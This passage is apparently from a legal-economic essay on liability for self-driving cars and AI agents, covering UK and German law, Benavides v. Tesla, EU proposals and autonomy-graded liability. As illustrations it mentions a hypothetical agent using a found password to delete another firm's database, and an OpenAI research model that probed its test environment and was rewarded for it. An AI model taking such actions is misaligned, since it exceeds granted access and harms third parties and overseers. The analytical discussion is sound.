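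SAE meant the levels as technical descriptions, but lawyers soon attached legal consequences to the step from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 system may do all the steering and braking for an hour, yet the person is still the driver. The chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reads, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". A Level 2 driver who misses a stop sign because of a text message has therefore been careless in the ordinary sense. At Level 3 the same person is allowed to look away, so it would be odd to blame them for not seeing the sign, and either someone else pays for the harm or the victim does.

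The line thus depends on who is supposed to be watching. A car's level is a poor measure of how well it drives, since a Level 2 system may drive better than a Level 3 system that works only in slow traffic.

### Britain's two statutes

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 settles who compensates the victim. Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway while its owner watches a film, and it hits a motorcyclist. A British road claim normally depends on a careless driver, but here the owner may have done nothing wrong. Under the Act, the car's insurer owes the motorcyclist compensation directly if he shows that the car caused the accident while driving itself, and he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If he was riding too fast, the insurer can reduce the payment.

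The insurer can then recover its money from anyone who was liable to the motorcyclist, such as the manufacturer of a faulty sensor. The companies still have to argue over the technical questions, but the victim doesn't wait for the result.

The 2018 Act also lets an insurer refuse an owner's own claim if the owner altered the software against the terms of the policy, or skipped an update that they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer would still pay the motorcyclist, and could then seek the money from the owner if the policy allowed.

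The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds an approval system. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test", meaning that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". This is close to the line between Levels 2 and 3, though the test doesn't use SAE's numbers. The principles for judging safety must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

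The authorisation covers particular features of the vehicle. For each one, the government must specify where and in what circumstances it passes the test, how a person switches it on and off, and whether it needs someone in the car who could take control. If a vehicle has several such features, it must be possible to tell which one, if any, was on at a given moment.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. The company must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing. If the vehicle commits a traffic offence or stops meeting the requirements, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the government can also order the company to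 provide redress to road users who suffered loss or even "annoyance" because the company broke a requirement.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes the definition as someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature of the right kind is on. A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity covers only criminal liability, because the insurer already handles compensation, and the user is still responsible for a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car.

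The immunity raises the problem of how to hand control back, which the Act addresses with a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control by the end of a set period. The government must make rules to ensure, as far as practicable, that any lawful user, including one with disabilities, can perceive the demand and that the period is long enough to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that time, give a second signal at the end, and deal safely with a user who never responds. A user who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period expires, but the car is still supposed to protect everyone else from the user's failure to take control.

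The Act allows the government to license operators for journeys with nobody in charge, such as robotaxi rides. These operators would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The 2018 Act is in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms, but it applies only to cars that the government has listed as self-driving. That list was still empty when Parliament passed the second Act in May 2024. The sections of the 2024 Act that extend vehicle-tampering offences to software took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the permit scheme for self-driving passenger services followed on 15 May.

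No vehicle can be authorised until Parliament approves the statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that a consultation on the draft would run until 9 September, and the government aims in its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* to have the whole Act working in 2027. Until then, no user-in-charge has immunity.

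### Germany's changes of 2017 and 2021

German law had a smaller gap to fill. A car's keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody drove carelessly, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim against the keeper whether a person or a computer was steering. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

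The 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act allowed a driver to turn away from the traffic while a highly automated system drives. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks or when it is obvious that they should. A driver who follows these rules can use the permission to rebut the presumption of fault.

Parliament also doubled the maximum a keeper owes without fault for deaths and injuries, from €5 million to €10 million, when an accident results from the use of such a system. This is the closest either country comes to an amount of liability that rises with automation, but the maximum has only these two values.

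The 2021 amendments allowed vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority approves the area. The keeper must appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but who does not have to watch it constantly. On Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, this supervisor would be an approver.

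Germany's rules also require cars to record data. Under the 2017 rules, a car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The 2021 rules require much more data from driverless vehicles. The British Act leaves the details to regulations, which the government is still preparing.

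### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but it did not brake or sound a warning. It went through the junction and hit the SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

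Both sides agreed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that he would have avoided the crash if he had looked up. Tesla argued that he was therefore the only legal cause of the crash. This is much the same as the argument behind the tool label, that the human should answer for the result because the human drove and the car assisted.

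Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument before the trial, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. McGee's unsafe driving did not settle whether Tesla's design had also contributed, particularly since he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the design had made drivers complacent and too reliant on Autopilot.

Much of that evidence came from the car's records. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it gave him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, put the car in park, shift back into drive and resume Autopilot. On the fatal journey he had received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to its manual, the steering system was only for highways and limited-access roads,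 but the software let him use it on a rural two-lane road.

The level label did help Tesla. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). The jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Its share of the compensation to Benavides's estate was $19.5 million. These two awards imply total losses of about $129 million, so dividing the fault spared Tesla roughly $86 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. The label can't account for all of that saving, because a driver groping for his phone at 62 miles per hour would have looked careless in any car.

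The division of fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which were $200 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages, or at most three times its share of the compensation, or about $128 million. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in February Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending there in August. Bloom's ruling is the latest known decision, and the appeal could still reduce or eliminate the award.

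Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reports that a jury cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the claim came from the driver's side. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had accepted no warnings and had no say in how McGee used the car, much like the fitness studio whose booking system an agent allegedly broke into. Two trials with different facts cannot prove that this explains the different results, but an argument about who agreed to supervise is bound to sound weaker against someone who had not agreed to anything.

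### Did the rules change anything?

Nobody can yet measure the British scheme's effect on safety or claims, because its central parts are not in operation. Germany has had its rules for longer, but they have applied to few cars. Mercedes-Benz began selling the first Level 3 system there in 2022, five years after the law allowed it, so a lack of legal permission was evidently not the only thing holding manufacturers back. At first the system worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour. With so few cars in such slow traffic, any change in accident figures would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

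There is somewhat more evidence about design. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise, which also needed an attentive driver, already blocked its use outside its intended roads. Two manufacturers facing the same division of responsibility had therefore made different design choices under the same label. In late 2020 Tesla told California's motor vehicle regulator that its system for city streets was only Level 2, which kept it outside the state's permit and reporting rules for testing automated cars. A threshold gives a company a reason to classify its product just below it, and this classification rested on the driver's duty to watch, however much of the driving the car did.

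The most prominent claim about incentives comes from the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), in which the Chamber and three other business associations predict that the *Benavides* verdict will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features for fear of huge awards. They have a reasonable point that safety features involve trade-offs, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind. But the associations have an interest in smaller verdicts, and their claim is a forecast. The verdict could as easily push manufacturers to monitor drivers more closely, as Cadillac did. It also penalized a Level 2 design, so it is weak evidence about rules that change at Level 3.

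Britain is regulating car advertising to try to prevent the confusion that Autopilot created. From 7 January 2027, firms may not describe a car to British customers with words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "drive itself" unless the government has listed or authorised the car. The Florida court described a Tesla commercial, made before McGee bought his car, that included the line "The car is driving itself", which would almost certainly break the rule. "Autopilot" is not among the protected words, but a separate offence, due to come into force later, covers any wording likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself safely.

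### What carries over to AI agents

Britain and Germany both use a threshold. In Britain, the insurer's duty to pay depends on whether an authorised car was driving itself, and it does not grow as the software takes on more of the work. German law adds a second threshold for vehicles without a driver. Neither legislature tried to calculate shares of the loss from the level of automation, though some scholars propose doing so for AI agents. With a threshold, a court has to establish only a few facts, which suits AI agents because their session logs can support only coarse distinctions. The drawback is that liability changes suddenly at the threshold, which is why Tesla's classification of its city system mattered so much.

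An authority also fixes the category before anyone drives, for stated roads and conditions. After an accident, lawyers may argue over whether the feature was on, but they do not need rival experts to rate the car. The measurements of AI agents discussed earlier have no such official status. A developer, a deployer or an expert witness picks the scale, often after the harm.

*Benavides* suggests that even with good records, parties can dispute how a category applies in practice. They agreed on Level 2 but not on which Autopilot functions were still working once McGee pressed the accelerator. The software was steering while his foot controlled the speed. Such mixed states are normal for AI agents. The payroll engineer changed her agent's level with a single setting, and could have changed it back a minute later. British law limits such changes in cars by approving only particular features,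 making it an offence to tamper with their software and letting insurers penalise owners who do so. Users of AI agents are free to change permissions, and the products encourage this.

Driving is also a single task, though a hard one. Regulators can compare a car with a careful and competent human driver because people roughly agree on what such a driver does. An agent may write code, negotiate a sponsorship and clean up a database in the same day, and no single human standard covers all three. An authority could perhaps test an agent that only issues refunds of up to $200 for one shop, but not a general-purpose agent with a browser and a company credit card, because nobody can list in advance the conditions in which it will work. OpenAI's agents did not even stay within the test conditions that the company had set.

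Agents are easier to regulate than cars in one respect. A car at motorway speed has to keep driving safely until a distracted person takes back control, which is why the British rules on the transition demand are so elaborate. Most agents can stop and wait for an answer, and delaying a purchase until morning seldom hurts anyone. A rule requiring an agent to ask before taking an irreversible step would therefore be less of a burden than the equivalent rule for cars.

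Insurance is the hardest part of the car laws to copy for AI agents. British and German motorists must already carry insurance, every car has a registration number, and insurers know a great deal about what crashes cost. Most AI agents have no register or compulsory insurance, and people harmed by an agent may be unable to find out whose it was. The 2018 Act also covers only death, injury and damage to property, and German keepers are liable for similar harm. Even if the British rule applied to AI agents, it would not have helped the customer who lost a place in a fitness class or the copyright owners whose work an agent copied.

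## How would liability graduated by autonomy divide a loss?

British and German car law changes who pays once a machine takes over the driving. Some European politicians and researchers have proposed a more gradual shift for robots and AI agents, with the developer's responsibility growing as the machine acts more independently. The idea dates to at least 2017, but the European Union has not made it law.

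### The European Parliament's two attempts

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on harm by robots. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". It reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the harder it is to regard them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user.

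Paragraph 56 proposes graduated liability. Once a court knows who is ultimately responsible, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The more autonomous the robot and the longer its training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. If a nursing home's only instruction to a care robot is to help at mealtimes, and the robot scalds a resident, whoever trained it would presumably bear most of the responsibility. Members added that, at least for now, a human must be responsible, not the robot.

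A judge would struggle to apply this paragraph, because it contains no formula and does not define a trainer, who could be the manufacturer or an owner who teaches the robot a new task. Members also warned against confusing skills a robot gets from training with skills it teaches itself. In AI agents the two overlap, because developers often train a model by letting it try things and rewarding what works. OpenAI's research model learned to probe its surroundings partly in this way. Members were not thinking of purely digital agents either, since their list of a smart robot's characteristics includes "at least a minor physical support".

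The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Commission could decline to follow it but had to give reasons if it did (Insurance Journal, 2017).

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes a complete draft regulation that would make "operators" liable. A frontend operator, usually the deployer, has some control over the system's risk and also benefits from its operation. A backend operator, such as the developer of an online agent, continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. In 2017 Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused, but by 2020 it saw no need for AI to have legal personality.

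Under the draft, a victim could recover the whole loss from any operator. The operators would then divide it among themselves according to their "respective degrees of control" over the risk, and if one could not pay, the others would cover the shortfall. Members defined control as any action that influences how the system operates and so how much risk it creates for other people.

The draft thus replaced autonomy with control as the basis for dividing a loss. But members reasoned that the more autonomous a system is, the more influence its backend operator has, for example through updates. Greater autonomy would therefore tend to raise the developer's share.

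Autonomy also helped determine which systems counted as high-risk. Operators of those systems would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious financial loss, and would have to carry insurance. Operators of all other systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault. Neither group could avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. California banned the same defence five years later.

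The European Parliament passed this resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed the narrower AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

### A scale designed for liability

*Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024) proposed an autonomy scale for AI agents, modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, as a "useful first step" towards legal categories. Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and Connor Dunlop developed the scale with Oliver Sussman in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

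Their five levels depend on three variables. The first is the range of the agent's functions, from a few predefined tasks to broad, open-ended goals. The second is control, meaning whether the user or the system decides when and how the agent acts. The third is access to the outside world, from a closed system to a limited set of websites to the whole web.

The control variable owes something to Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, who describe five kinds of program:

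| Program | What the human controls | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor, which only displays the model's output | Everything | Nothing |
| Router, in which the model picks between prepared paths | How functions are carried out | When |
| Tool call | Which functions are carried out | How |
| Multi-step agent, which also decides whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
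| Fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

Soder and her co-authors added the user's role and access to the outside world, which Feng and colleagues' levels leave out. Their brief then links the levels to liability, but its summary and main text divide liability at different points.

| Level | What the agent does | Who is liable, in the summary | Who is liable, in the main text | Strict liability? |
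|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A few narrow tasks, closely overseen by the user | Largely the user | The user | Unlikely |
| 3 | More advanced decisions within a limited range, with control points such as approval of payments | Responsibility starts moving to developers | The user | Unlikely |
| 4 | Broad goals, with checks such as a limited set of websites, approval of plans and sign-off for payments | Responsibility is moving to developers | Liability moves away from the user | Depends on how well the checks reduce the risk |
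| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human intervention and very open access | Developers and providers bear more | Liability moves away from the user | Possibly |

The summary and the main text are inconsistent about level 3. According to the summary, the developer of a level 3 agent already carries some of the responsibility, but the main text treats the user as "in charge" and therefore liable. Elsewhere the main text contrasts the standard of care at levels 1 and 2 with the standard at levels 4 and 5, and leaves out level 3. An agent that does much of its work alone but stops for certain approvals could easily be rated level 3, so a legislature that adopted the scale would have to settle how to divide liability at that level.

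The brief also sorts everyone into developers and users. Anyone who builds the model, supplies the software around it or otherwise shapes what the agent can do is a developer. A shop that sets up a refund agent for its customers could be either, because it both shapes the agent's functions and gives the agent its job.

### Four things that could rise with the level

"Responsibility shifts to the developer" can mean several legal changes. As autonomy increases, legislators could raise the standard of care or change the share of the loss, the burden of proof, or the rules on insurance and official approval. They could also combine these, as the Parliament did in 2020.

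Raising the standard of care would change existing law least. If an agent fills in forms under supervision, a careful user reads each form before it goes out. Nobody can review every action of an agent that works on the open web for days, so a careful user would instead pick a suitable agent, restrict the accounts it can reach and check on it regularly. The developer of such an agent would need to provide monitoring, approval prompts for dangerous actions and a way to stop it. Interface suggests explicit guidelines on what users and developers should do at each level of autonomy. In the companion paper *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue that existing technical and social research can help courts decide which harms from agents are foreseeable.

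A court would have to place the agent roughly on the scale, work out what each party could have done at that level, and then decide whether a failure to do it caused the harm. If everyone took reasonable care, the victim would get nothing. Strict liability at the top of the scale would entitle the victim to compensation even then, without the court having to examine anyone's care.

Dividing the loss by autonomy level requires more precision, because the court needs a number. American juries already assign percentages of blame, as in *Benavides*, but only after hearing what each party did. A rule that fixed shares by level would set them before anyone had looked at the parties' conduct. The law would also have to specify whether a defendant's share limits what the victim can collect from that defendant or only determines how the defendants divide the loss among themselves afterwards.

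Legislators could leave the burden of proof with the victim when an agent has little autonomy and move it to the developer or deployer when autonomy is high. This would help victims who cannot link an unsupervised system's output to any human act or omission, a difficulty that *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes. The court would only have to decide whether the agent's autonomy was above a set threshold and then hear the defendant's evidence.

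Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, for example, an operator could clear itself by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. A rule of this kind can decide the case when the logs are missing or ambiguous, but it makes little difference when they clearly show what went wrong.

Compulsory insurance and official authorisation leave the court the least to decide, because someone classifies the agent before any harm occurs. The court checks whether the agent caused the loss and whether the policy covers it. The insurer pays and can then claim against whoever was at fault, as with self-driving cars in Britain. Interface leaves open whether level 5 agents should need authorisation for some high-risk or open-ended uses. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

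Such a scheme would need legislation, since judges cannot create it themselves, as well as an authority able to classify agents and insurers willing to cover them. In 2020 the European Parliament recognized that insurers had too little data on AI risks to design suitable products. Members worried that leaving compulsory cover to the market alone would make premiums disproportionately high and lead operators to buy the cheapest policy instead of the best one. They also opposed using public money at EU level to fill gaps in insurance.

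### A deleted database

Suppose a design studio asks an agent to free up space on a rented server. The agent finds an old password in a file, uses it to open a storage account, concludes that a large database there is abandoned and deletes it. The database belongs to a translation agency that the studio has never dealt with, and the loss is $100,000. Assume for simplicity that one firm built both the model and the agent, and that the law allows compensation for this kind of loss.

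Under the tool label, the studio owes the whole $100,000 if the court stops at attribution, but it owes nothing in a negligence claim if it was careful. Under strict liability for developers, the developer owes the $100,000 in both cases.

Under the graduated rule, the developer might bear 20 percent of the loss at level 2 and 80 percent at level 4. These shares are illustrative, because neither the Parliament nor Interface set any percentages. At level 2, the agent proposed deleting the database and someone at the studio agreed. At level 4, the studio approved a general plan to remove unused files, and the agent chose the database itself.

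| Rule | Developer pays | Studio pays | Agency bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool label, if the court stops at attribution | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Tool label, if the agency must prove carelessness and the studio was careful | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Strict developer liability | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Graduated shares, level 2 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Graduated shares, level 4 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

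The two graduated rows assume that both firms are liable. Paragraph 56 of the 2017 resolution applies only once a court has established who is responsible. If responsibility depends on carelessness and both firms were careful, the agency gets nothing at either level. If the firms owe their shares even when careful, the agency is always paid, but a careful studio owes $20,000 at level 4. That rule may be acceptable for a business that profits from the agent, but it would be hard on a family that used an agent to organize its photographs.

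The rows also hold only if both firms can pay. Suppose the agent was at level 2 and the studio goes bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the agency collects $20,000 from the developer and loses $80,000. Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, the developer would pay the full $100,000 and could not recover the studio's $80,000, so the agent's low level would hardly protect the developer.

In this example, moving the agent from level 2 to level 4 shifts $60,000 of the loss from the studio to the developer. If the evidence makes the two levels equally likely, the developer can expect to pay $50,000 on average. An expert witness who persuades the court to raise its estimate of the chance of level 4 from 50 to 75 percent is worth $15,000 to the studio, and the developer has the same reason to hire one. For a loss ten times larger, the expert is worth $150,000.

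This argument doesn't matter to the agency if it can collect the full amount from either firm. The 2020 draft would have kept victims out of such disputes by barring operators from claiming against each other until the victim had received full compensation. Without that rule, the agency might have to wait for its money while the two firms argued about the difference between level 2 and level 4.

### Levels that change during a task

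*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts two extremes. A chatbot user controls the output through repeated prompts and normally answers for the result. A fully autonomous system can cause harm that its maker could not have foreseen, and nobody may be responsible for it. A single agent can move from near the first extreme to near the second in one evening, as the payroll company's agent did.

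Suppose the studio approves the first 40 of the agent's 100 commands, at level 2, and lets the other 60 run at level 4. The last command deletes the database. If the court uses the level at the moment of harm, the developer pays $80,000. If it uses an average weighted by the number of commands, the developer pays 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56 percent, or $56,000.

The average level is a poor rule, because approving 40 harmless commands had nothing to do with the deletion. The level at the moment of harm is better but can mislead. At the tenth command, the studio might have approved a list that named the database for deletion, and the agent merely carried it out an hour later. In that case the approval matters more than the agent's level when it deleted the database. A court would need the session log to find the last human decision that could have prevented the loss.

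Interface suggests that a prompt or an override could hand responsibility back to a user who is able, and required, to intervene. But a message that arrives at 3 a.m., with 30 seconds to answer before the agent proceeds, gives a sleeping user no real chance to intervene. If it counted as a handover, developers could add such messages to reduce their own share of the loss. Since most agents can wait for an answer, a court could reasonably refuse to count a prompt whose default was to go ahead.

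### Users who raise the permissions

In the example, the studio can cut its share of the loss from 80 to 20 percent by changing a setting. This is perverse, because the studio makes the situation more dangerous and the developer pays more.

On Zheng and colleagues' scale, an organisation's permission level reflects how much accountability it is willing to accept, and an agent should never operate above that level. A deployer who gives an agent more freedom therefore accepts more responsibility for it. Soder and her co-authors reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they start from the user's loss of control. A court can reconcile the two views by asking who raised the agent's autonomy. If the developer supplied the agent without an approval step, the developer should bear the consequences. If the studio switched off a working approval step, it should keep most of its original share.

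American product law partly supports this. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* notes that when a product works as intended and the harm results from the user's misuse or modification, the user is typically liable. But the developer designed the auto-approval switch and expected people to use it, so turning it on is hardly misuse. A developer that let users apply the switch to irreversible deletions, without a warning or a backup, would also have been careless.

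### Model maker, agent builder and open weights

One firm built everything in the database example, but often one company trains the model and another builds the agent around it. Interface would usually hold such companies jointly responsible, because a victim cannot tell which of them had decisive control. At level 4, the agency could therefore claim the developers' $80,000 from either company, and the two companies would then have to split it.

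A loss could be divided between the agent builder and the model maker by degree of control. If the builder had removed a confirmation step that the model maker recommended, the builder might bear $60,000 and the model maker $20,000. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This would often give a wealthy model maker a larger share than control alone would.

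If a small builder went bankrupt, joint responsibility would leave the model maker with the whole $80,000. The model maker would then have a reason to check what its customers build, and perhaps to refuse smaller customers. It could also make builders agree to reimburse it, the kind of cost-shifting the British Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether EU law should prevent clauses that exclude liability, including in contracts between businesses.

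Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its publisher keeps no logs of what users do with it and cannot update their copies or switch an agent off. In the 2020 draft, a backend operator has to define the technology's features and provide data and support "on a continuous basis". A publisher that releases a model and does nothing more would not qualify. The studio, as the frontend operator, would owe the agency the full $100,000, though it could still have a product liability claim against the publisher if the model was defective.

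Interface's broad definition of developers produces the opposite result, because it includes whoever built the base model. The publisher could owe $80,000 for a deletion by an agent it did not know existed, running at a level of autonomy the studio chose. This is hard to reconcile with the brief's principle that liability should follow control. The publisher had some control, but only before release, when it decided how to train the model, what to test and whether to publish it. Under a fair rule, the publisher's liability would depend on those decisions and not on the level of autonomy at which a stranger later ran the model.

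Someone may also have altered the model between the publisher and the studio. If an anonymous volunteer removed the model's training against destructive commands and posted the result online, the agency could not pursue that person. The 2020 draft covers a similar case. If a third party interferes with an AI system by modifying it and cannot be traced or cannot pay, the operator must still compensate the victim. The studio would thus bear the risk of choosing a model from an unknown source, a risk it could have avoided.

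### The worry about careless users

Soder and her co-authors raise an objection to their own proposal. A user has little opportunity to control a level 5 agent, so a simple rule that less control means less liability would largely protect the user. People might then release very autonomous agents carelessly, believing they were "off the hook" for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

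Graduated liability can make it cheaper for the studio to leave the agent unsupervised. Suppose close supervision costs $500 in staff time per job and lowers the chance of a $100,000 accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected loss falls from $1,000 to $100, so supervision is worth paying for. But at level 2 the studio bears 80 percent of any loss, so a supervised job costs it $500 plus an expected $80. If it leaves the agent alone at level 4, it bears 20 percent of any loss, or an expected $200. The studio therefore saves $380 by not supervising, while the total expected cost to everyone rises from $600 to $1,000.

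The developer would expect to pay $800 for each unsupervised job and might charge the studio more for that setting. It could charge more only if it knew how the studio was using the agent. A developer running the agent on its own servers often would know, but the publisher of an open-weight model would not.

The Interface researchers reply that a good rule should leave both users and developers with some responsibility. Users should have to take care in deciding whether to deploy an agent, which one to use and how to oversee it. Developers should have to build safeguards, share information about the agent's safety and reliability, and give people real opportunities to intervene. The researchers add that users have to take more care in selecting an agent than in selecting a self-driving car, because no authority approves agents.

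This answers the objection if the level changes only the standard of care. At level 5 the studio's duty would largely shift from watching each step to deciding whether to deploy the agent at all, and a studio that gave an untested agent all of the studio's passwords could still be liable for the full loss. The reply fails if the level sets fixed shares. A studio that owes 20 percent at level 4 owes $20,000 whether it spent a week testing the agent or installed it in five minutes.

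A legislature could treat the shares as a starting point and let the court increase the studio's portion for carelessness. The careless studio might then pay $70,000 at level 4 and the careful one $20,000. But the court would have to examine how each side behaved, which it would not need to do if the shares were fixed.

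## How does each rule change what developers spend on safety?

A deployer that owes 20 percent of a loss however it behaves has little reason to pay for supervision. Developers make the same kind of calculation when they decide how much to spend on safety. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) starts with a party that can spend money to make an accident less likely.

Call the spending x, or care. It covers anything that lowers the risk, such as testing, safer training or software that watches the agent and stops it. The probability of harm is p(x), which falls as x rises, and the loss if harm happens is L. A developer that expects to pay a share s of the loss picks the x that minimises

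x + s p(x) L

The whole loss falls on someone under any liability rule, so the total expected cost is x + p(x)L. The developer's own expected cost equals that total only when s is 1.

Suppose one customer's agent could cause a loss, L, of $1 million. Without care, the chance of harm is 4 percent. Spending $10,000 on care cuts it to 2 percent, and spending $25,000 cuts it to 1 percent. The total cost of care and expected harm is then $40,000, $30,000 or $35,000, so $10,000 is the best amount to spend. Going from $10,000 to $25,000 would cost another $15,000 and prevent only $10,000 of expected harm.

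| Rule | Developer's expected cost with no care | With care of 10 | With care of 25 | Developer spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | 40 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
| Negligence, with the standard set at 10 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 80 percent share | 32 | 26 | 33 | 10 |
| 50 percent share | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 or 10 |
| 20 percent share | 8 | 14 | 27 | 0 |
| No liability | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

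The developer spends 10 on safety under both full strict liability and a well-set negligence standard. Under strict liability, it does so because the spending saves it 20 in expected damages, while under negligence it does so because it then owes nothing.

### What a graduated share buys

Spending 10 prevents 20 of expected harm, but a developer who bears a share s of the liability saves only 20s. The developer therefore gains from the spending only if s is above one half. With the illustrative shares used earlier, 20 percent at level 2 and 80 percent at level 4, the developer spends the right amount at level 4 and nothing at level 2. Raising the level 2 share from 20 to 45 percent would shift more of the cost of harm to the developer but would not make the agent safer, because the share would still be below one half.

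The threshold of one half comes from this example's numbers. If the same care cost 15, it would still be worth buying, but the developer would buy it only if it were liable for more than 75 percent of the harm. To place the steps well, a legislature would need to know what care costs and how well it works, which is the same information a court needs to set a negligence standard.

The sudden jump appears because the developer has only three options. If it could instead spend any amount x on care, and the probability of harm were 0.4/(10 + x), that probability would be 4 percent with no care and 2 percent with spending of 10. The developer would minimise x + 400s/(10 + x), where s is its share of the loss, by spending x = 20√s − 10. A developer that bears the whole loss again spends 10. With a share of 0.8 it spends about 7.9, with 0.5 about 4.1, and with 0.25 or less nothing. Total cost rises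 from 30 to about 30.2, 32.4 and 40 respectively, so it rises only slightly when the developer bears most of the loss and much more when its share is low.

Supporters of graduated liability could fairly defend a low developer share at level 2 where the developer can do little to prevent harm, because a person approves each step there and is better placed to prevent it. But the developer can often do a lot, since it decides how clearly the agent describes a dangerous command before anyone approves it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general lesson from accident economics that where several parties can each reduce harm, a party with no exposure will tend to invest too little.

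Shares of one loss also have to add up to 100 percent, so the developer and the deployer cannot both face the whole loss. A negligence rule can still give both a reason to take proper care. Shavell shows this for an injurer and a victim: if the injurer meets its standard of care, it owes nothing, so the victim faces the full loss and takes proper care too. The same reasoning works for a developer and a deployer, provided that the deployer is liable for whatever the careful developer is not.

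### Negligence, strict liability and the number of agents

A court applying strict liability only has to measure the loss. A court applying negligence also has to work out that 10 was the right amount and find out whether the developer spent it. If the court wrongly set the standard at 25, the developer would comply, because 25 is less than the 30 it would expect to pay if it spent 10 and owed damages. Total cost would be 35.

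Under negligence, a developer has no legal reason to take a precaution that courts cannot see, because courts cannot include it in the standard of care. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how it rewards a model during training. Outsiders know from OpenAI's own publication that its research model had earned rewards for some of its probing.

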